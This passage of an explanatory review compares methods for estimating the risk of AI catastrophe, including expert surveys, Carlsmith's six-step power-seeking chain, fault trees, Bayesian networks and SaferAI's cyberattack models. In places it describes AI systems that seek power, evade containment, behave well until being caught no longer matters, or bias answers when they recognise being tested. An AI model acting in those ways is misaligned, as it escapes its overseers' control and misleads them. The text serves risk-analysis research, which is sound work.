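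MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures into one overall probability, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same disaster. Adding the chances gives 180%, so at least some of the catastrophes must be able to happen together.

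The categories also mix causes with outcomes. If competition led a company to release an unsafe model, and someone used it to make a biological weapon, experts could reasonably count this case under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Anyone building a network would need to put these events in order before calculating anything from them.

Even a single figure is easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The underlying study also counted $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that costly would qualify even if it killed nobody.

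### Whether panels ask the right questions

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* criticises the usual design, in which a panel gives many conditional forecasts of one outcome. It argues that people build their picture of the world from different basic concepts, or "primitives". Someone who sees two questions as signs of competent institutions may consider them almost the same, while someone else may consider them entirely separate.

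An example with two invented forecasters shows what the usual questions can miss. Arjun and Bernice both put the risk of catastrophe at 8%, and both give a treaty and a strict domestic law a 50% chance each. Both put the risk at 4% if the treaty is adopted, and also at 4% if the law is. Arjun thinks competent governments would adopt both measures and incompetent ones neither, and that competence is what matters. Bernice thinks the two measures are independent and that each cuts the risk by two thirds.

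| | Arjun | Bernice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with a treaty | 4% | 4% |
| Risk with a law | 4% | 4% |
| Risk with both | 4% | 2% |
| Risk with neither | 12% | 18% |

A survey that asked about the treaty and the law separately would find no disagreement. One remedy in the post is to let people build their own trees and then forecast on each other's. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, one forecaster chose to split the future by whether superintelligent AI arrives within ten years, which they gave a 40% chance. They put the chance of AI causing a million deaths at 70% if superintelligent AI arrives by then and 20% if it doesn't, which comes to 40% overall. Anyone who disagrees with the overall figure can see which of the three estimates behind it to question.

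The criticism is sound about structure but less fair to Rosenberg and colleagues' project, which the post gives as an example. Their participants proposed many of the cruxes themselves and spent weeks discussing how the cruxes fitted together. Personal trees are also hard to average, and a panel of 300 people with 300 different trees would have few shared forecasts to compare. There's no good evidence yet that personal trees produce more accurate forecasts. The post's own trial, a small session at a 2023 conference, measured how informative people found the questions, not whether their forecasts improved.

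An easier remedy is to keep the shared questions and add a few about combinations. In the example, one question about the risk with both measures would be enough to reveal the difference. Language models could answer far more of these questions than people would be willing to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly set of forecasts by AI models, which already includes how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Models have overestimated rare events in other tests, so their answers may be more useful for finding important combinations than for estimating the risk.

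### Beliefs about risk and the risk itself

These surveys are good evidence of what informed people believe. They show that experts think the pace of AI progress matters a great deal, and that evidence persuasive to one group may not persuade another. But they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. If every expert relied on the same mistaken argument, surveying more of them would make the median more stable but not more accurate.

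Very low probabilities are unreliable even as measures of what people believe, because answers can depend on the question's format. The critic of the LEAP scenarios cites a survey the Institute published in 2023. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", beside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that this problem is particular to measuring low probabilities, and that the panel includes tests of such effects. Until those results are available, the ratio between the estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios seems more reliable than either figure alone, since the same people answered both questions in the same format.

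Researchers will be able to check forecasts of smaller harms sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion by 2031. Once it is clear which scenario came closest, researchers can score the forecasts that assumed it. But they can't observe losses under the other scenario, so they can't confirm that faster progress would cause the extra losses.

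## Models that chain probabilities from cause to AI catastrophe

Expert panels mostly forecast outcomes without stating the steps between them. Other analysts first decide which events would lead to a catastrophe and how those events are connected, then look for probabilities. Readers can check every link in such a model, but the result depends partly on which events and connections the analyst chose.

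### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplies the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

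| Step | Probability | Chance that the chain gets this far | Chance that it stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing perhaps $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
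| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Step 5 is far from certain because an AI system that seeks power may not get it. Carlsmith expects serious failures to provoke a response, such as product recalls, new laws or bans on some kinds of system, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries like the US to cut back on nuclear power. But AI might improve too fast for such corrections to work, and careful developers might lose business to reckless ones. A system might also behave well until being caught was no longer a risk.

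Small changes to the probabilities of the steps have a large combined effect. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points gives a result of 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He wouldn't have had to change his mind dramatically about any one step to reach the higher figure.

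The chain also implies how the forecast should change as events unfold. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original numbers but thinks the first two steps have already happened should put the risk at 9.9%. If the third step also happens, the risk rises to 24.7%.

### Whether long chains understate risk

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

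One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the criticism is right that forecasters can make real mistakes. They may fail to update the probabilities of later steps as they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. They may also avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't go above about 53% for six steps or 35% for ten, even if every step is practically certain.

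The reply is that Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so a long chain doesn't distort the final estimate if they are right. Carlsmith's report also includes an appendix on the dangers of multi-step arguments, and a shorter version of the argument again gave about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same person made both estimates and knew the first when making the second.

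The dispute is therefore about whether the later probabilities adequately account for the earlier steps. By step 5, companies have deployed unsafe systems despite the warning signs, and the damage has reached about $1 trillion. That history would be evidence of weak oversight and reckless competition. A forecaster who thinks humanity has a 40% chance of losing control of power-seeking AI in general would probably be too optimistic if they also gave step 5 a 40% chance.

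Readers can use the last column of the table to check the estimate without imagining every step coming true. Its six figures and the 5.1% risk of catastrophe cover every possibility and sum to 100%. They include a 31.2% chance that powerful AI becomes affordable and attractive to build but making it safe proves not much harder. A reader who finds that figure too high has reason to raise the probability of step 3. A long chain doesn't necessarily produce too low a probability, but it gives a forecaster more chances to make the same mistake. Carlsmith also presents the argument as one of several versions of the worry about AI, so the 5% leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

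### Fault trees and hand-built maps

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, broke a similar disaster into six conditions without giving any of them a probability. In their scenario, people build an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Their fault tree requires all of the following:

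- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can begin the process.
- Efforts to contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have required much more research. They instead added possible interventions, such as review boards for risky projects, and showed which conditions each might affect. This is useful even without probabilities because, in the model, blocking any one condition prevents the catastrophe. They also point out that the same intervention can lower the risk in one way and raise it in another. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but the enhanced humans might build a dangerous AI themselves.

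An analyst who assigned probabilities to the tree would have to account for links between the conditions. For example, more safety research could improve both containment and the AI's goals, but the tree doesn't show how much more likely one is to fail if the other does.

Even with probabilities assigned, the tree would measure a different risk from Carlsmith's chain. Carlsmith doesn't require AI to improve itself, and gives a 95% chance that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume for their analysis that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. If an AI took control and then treated people well, that outcome wouldn't count as a catastrophe in their tree, but it probably would in Carlsmith's chain.

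The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built a much larger network by hand. Its team mapped disagreements in the debate about AI risk, including how AI might reach human level, how suddenly it might improve and whether safety research would help. Its 2022 report describes software that can accept probabilities, but the project mainly produced the map, not a forecast.

Building such maps by hand is slow. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses a language model to extract the structure of a written argument and then add probabilities in a second stage, so a person can correct the structure first. One test case was Carlsmith's argument, which MTAIR had already modelled. Agreement with the hand-built version would show that the program can reproduce people's reading of the argument, but not that the argument is right.

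### Pilditch's Bayesian network

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference problems, argues in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* that a single chain is too simple because real events have several causes, and one cause can have several effects. Using a Bayesian network instead, Pilditch estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 1.68% (±1.25 percentage points) by 2070 and 6.53% (±4.32 points) by 2100.

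An illustration shows why Pilditch thinks structure matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI becomes feasible, and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so. The chance that someone builds it is 24%. Pilditch then adds incentives. There is a 60% chance of a strong incentive, and if AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it:

P(built) = 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%

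With incentives added, the forecaster's numbers imply a 56% chance that someone builds AGI if it is feasible, not 80%. The two-step chain also gives 16.8% when it uses 56%. Pilditch describes the original 24% as an overestimate caused by leaving out incentives, but the chain's arithmetic was correct. Adding incentives was valuable because it exposed a conflict between the forecaster's answers.

A shared cause creates a bigger risk of error. Pilditch notes that incentives could affect both whether someone builds AGI and whether they deploy it. Suppose the chance of deployment is 90% with a strong incentive and 30% without one. The weighted average is 66%, and multiplying that by the 16.8% chance that AGI is built gives an 11.1% chance that it is built and deployed. But if someone has built AGI, there was almost certainly a strong incentive, so the chance of deployment should be 88% and the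 correct result is 14.8%. A network makes this adjustment automatically, but in a chain the forecaster has to make it.

Most of the gap between Pilditch's 1.68% and Carlsmith's 5.1% seems to come from different views about timing rather than from Pilditch's use of a network. Pilditch also reports the risk assuming that AGI exists by each date, so readers can estimate the network's probability of AGI.

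| Model | Advanced AI exists by then | Catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Pilditch, by 2070 | 32% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Pilditch, by 2100 | 58% | 11.2% | 6.5% |

Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of advanced AI by 2070 is about twice Pilditch's, and Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it arrives is about one and a half times as high. Some of the difference in timing may reflect definitions, since an AI system could have the power-related skills Carlsmith specifies without being a full AGI. Measuring the effect of the models' structure alone would require putting the same estimates into both.

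Because of this split, the older figures can also be updated. For a reader now confident that AGI will exist well before 2070, Pilditch's 5.3% is a better starting point than 1.7%. Even 5.3% may be too low if AGI arrives early, because it includes futures in which AGI appears shortly before 2070 and has little time to cause harm.

### The AI Safety Camp map

The online tool that compares two people's views of AI risk uses a tree drawn by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The first split is whether AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely. If it does, the next split is whether the danger comes mainly from one dominant AI or from several. The single-AI branch then splits on whether the AI can model such a catastrophe and, if it can, whether it expects its own actions to cause one.

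The team describes the branches at each level as both independent and mutually exclusive. Two events with positive probability can't be both. Independence means that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the danger comes mainly from one AI and a 40% chance that it comes from several. The chance that both are true would be 24% if the events were independent, but zero if they are mutually exclusive. In that case, learning that the danger comes from one AI would cut the other probability from 40% to zero, and knowing whether either event is true would settle whether the other is. The team itself says that raising the probability of one branch must lower the others, which means the branches are not independent.

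The team may mean that the branches describe separate scenarios, or that users can set the risk within each branch separately. For example, a user can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% with one dominant AI and at any figure from 0 to 100% with several, without contradiction. With 15% for several, the total is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%. This calculation is correct for branches that cover every case without overlapping, so only the wording is wrong.

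It could still mislead someone combining the branches by hand. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe caused mainly by one AI and a 30% chance of one caused by several. The total is 70% because the two can't both happen, but the formula for independent risks would give 58%.

The tool also lets users enter a range for each answer, and the setting the team recommends treats errors in different answers as independent. But anyone who underestimates how hard it is to make AI safe will probably underestimate the danger in several branches. If two equally likely branches each have a 10% risk, give or take 5 percentage points, the uncertainty in the total risk is about 3.5 points if the errors are independent and 5 points if they have the same cause.

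The branches also overlap. The team's description of the danger from several AIs includes cases where no system could overcome all the others combined, but one of those systems might still account for most of the danger, which would fit the single-AI branch. Users who classify that case differently could give different probabilities even if they agree about the world. This would add to the usual influence of a tree's branches on people's answers.

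### SaferAI's networks of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to model narrower harms in more detail. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without help from AI.
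4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as a benchmark.
5. Estimate how each factor would change as AI ability increases.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

Murray and colleagues intend the method for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over AI. They don't claim that it suits gradual harms such as disruption to jobs. Their main test so far is the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which covers nine kinds of attack and measures harm in dollars:

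expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year.

Each scenario becomes a Bayesian network. The benchmark results are at the top, expressed as the hardest test task that the AI can complete, with arrows to the factors that AI ability could change. Every stage in a series has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the stages' chances. SaferAI sometimes left out a stage, or set it to 100%, to avoid double counting when another estimate already covered it. If any one of several methods would be enough for a stage, the network combines their chances of success as independent probabilities.

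The experts estimated each stage assuming success at the previous stage. The paper treats this as equivalent to assuming success at all the earlier stages. The two are equivalent if each stage can begin only after the earlier ones have succeeded, but the paper also says that the order in the model need not match the order of the attack. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to be skilled, with an 80% chance of success at every stage, or unskilled, with a 20% chance. The true probability of completing ten stages is 5.4%. Conditioning each stage only on the one before gives 1.6%, because this leaves out most of the evidence that the attacker is skilled. Including the benchmark score accounts for the AI's ability, but not for differences between the people using it.

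### How SaferAI combined human and machine estimates

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them estimated the factors for one scenario. Each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. To fill in all nine models, SaferAI also used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted with five different descriptions of an expert's background. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

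The program turns each estimate into a distribution. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, it uses a curve with the average

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest value is 10, the most likely 20 and the highest 90, the average is 30. Using only the experts' best guesses would ignore the chance of much higher values. The program then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the damage. After many repetitions, the results show how much the experts disagree and how uncertain each expert is.

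Drawing all the values from one expert at a time is a good design because it keeps each person's high and low estimates together. Averaging each factor across the panel first could combine one expert's view of how often attacks happen with another's view of how harmful they are. The conditional-tree study produced impossible group averages in much the same way.

The language model's probabilities were close to people's, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than people's, by as much as 70%. Because the formula multiplies the factors, two quantities that are each 70% too low would make the total about 11 times too low. In some cases, people's estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were more than ten times the model's.

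The human experts and the language model both made basic mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the starting value for attackers without it. The language model sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers *less*, although it had been told that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the real experts' did, perhaps only because five descriptions of an expert don't produce five independent views. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

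### Testing language models as a panel

SaferAI's comparison covered one scenario, and the human experts could have been wrong too. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) designed a broader test in *Scalable Delphi*, although Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyberattack study. They argue that if nobody can observe the true answer, an estimator should at least be accurate on similar questions with known answers and improve when given relevant evidence.

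For the first test, they hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.1's estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the other agents' average score.

Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. When they compared agents on the same kind of task, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Adding back the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, while adding descriptions of the benchmarks helped little. The language models were therefore using prior knowledge of the agents, as a human expert would. That's much easier than estimating the effects of an AI system unlike any that exists. In one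 benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the panel.

Comparisons with human panels gave a similar result. In an earlier cybersecurity study, two groups of human experts differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's study, the language models' estimates were again close to people's for probabilities but further from them for quantities. They also repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise. For 2050 with high warming, the language models forecast that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two language models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

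One disagreement came from a misread condition. SaferAI asked about the average amount paid by ransomware victims who pay. The instructions gave a starting figure of $550,000 and mentioned that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two, which gives $165,000, the average over *all* victims. After Lorenz and Fritz made the condition explicit, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. The mistake would make an estimate 70% too low, which matches the largest gap SaferAI reported. However, SaferAI used a different model, and the match may be a coincidence.

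The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true benchmark score only 39–80% of the time. In the repeat of SaferAI's study, changing the simulated expert's background moved the first answer by 2.4 percentage points, while changing the language model moved it by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of each other's views, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Comparing different language models is therefore a better way to judge how uncertain the estimates are than adding more simulated experts to one model.

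These tests support using language models to produce individual estimates, especially when good evidence is available. They don't show whether those estimates are consistent with one another. Lorenz and Fritz let the analyst choose whether to ask related questions in one conversation or in separate ones.

### One probability for any cause

Automated networks can also combine causes incorrectly. Marx's hackathon prototype used a single probability for each event, regardless of which or how many of its causes had happened.

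This can badly mislead someone choosing what to prevent. In an invented example, a strong cause has a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of leading to disaster if it does. A weak cause has a 50% chance of happening but only a 2% chance of leading to disaster. The causes are independent, and the chance of disaster if both happen is 51%, so the overall risk is 5.95%. To get the same total, the shortcut has to use a 10.8% chance of disaster whenever at least one cause is present.

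| | Correct risk | Risk with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing prevented | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| Strong cause prevented | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Weak cause prevented | 5.0% | 1.1% |

The shortcut gives the right total but the wrong cause to prevent, which is a serious fault in a program designed to rank interventions. Asking for a separate probability for each cause and combining them with the noisy-OR rule would avoid the problem here, and a language model could answer the extra questions with little extra compute.

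### Unsolved problems in assigning probabilities

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of open problems based on a workshop with 22 experts. One is deciding whom to ask for estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity well enough to judge how one affects the other. Superforecasters are good at estimating probabilities, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to questions such as how much a particular AI ability would help at one stage of an attack.

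Language models are cheaper than human experts and always available, but using them is partly circular because they would be estimating the dangers of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and better at recognising when they are being tested, their answers may become biased in ways that serve the model rather than the analyst. Agreement with human experts wouldn't show that a model's answers are reliable, since the experts often disagree with each other and might be wrong.

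Better tests of AI systems would reduce the need for expert judgement. Most current tests, such as benchmarks, measure whether an AI can complete a task under controlled conditions, but a risk model requires the probability that a real person would use that ability successfully against defenders who adapt. Experts have to estimate that probability, and the workshop paper gives no agreed method for combining their estimates with test results and records of past incidents.

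When evidence is scarce, adding detail can make the problem worse, because each extra event requires more estimates and assumptions. A complicated model may look precise while its result depends heavily on a few guesses. A simpler model is easier to check, but it may leave out the combination of events that matters most. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, the workshop participants suggested that many current models give something closer to a minimum estimate of the risk than a full one. A minimum estimate may be enough to compare safeguards, but it isn't enough to declare a system safe.

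Jackson and colleagues favour using several models with different structures. If the models give similar results, confidence in those results should increase, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter. But similar results are strong evidence only if the models are reasonably independent. Pilditch's network, for example, draws mainly on existing estimates from AI experts and other participants in the debate, so its agreement with another model based on the same estimates would be weak evidence that either was right. Models of AI catastrophe also have no track records, so forecasters can't give more weight to the more accurate ones, as they can with weather models.

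The hardest problem is validating a model, because the catastrophes it describes haven't happened and its purpose is to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead, for instance by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI system helps novices with a task and comparing the result with the model's estimate. These trials can test the early steps of a route to catastrophe far more easily than the later ones, such as whether governments would regain control after a major failure. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence behind every assumption, so that analysts know which probabilities to revise when a more capable AI appears or an attack takes an unexpected form.
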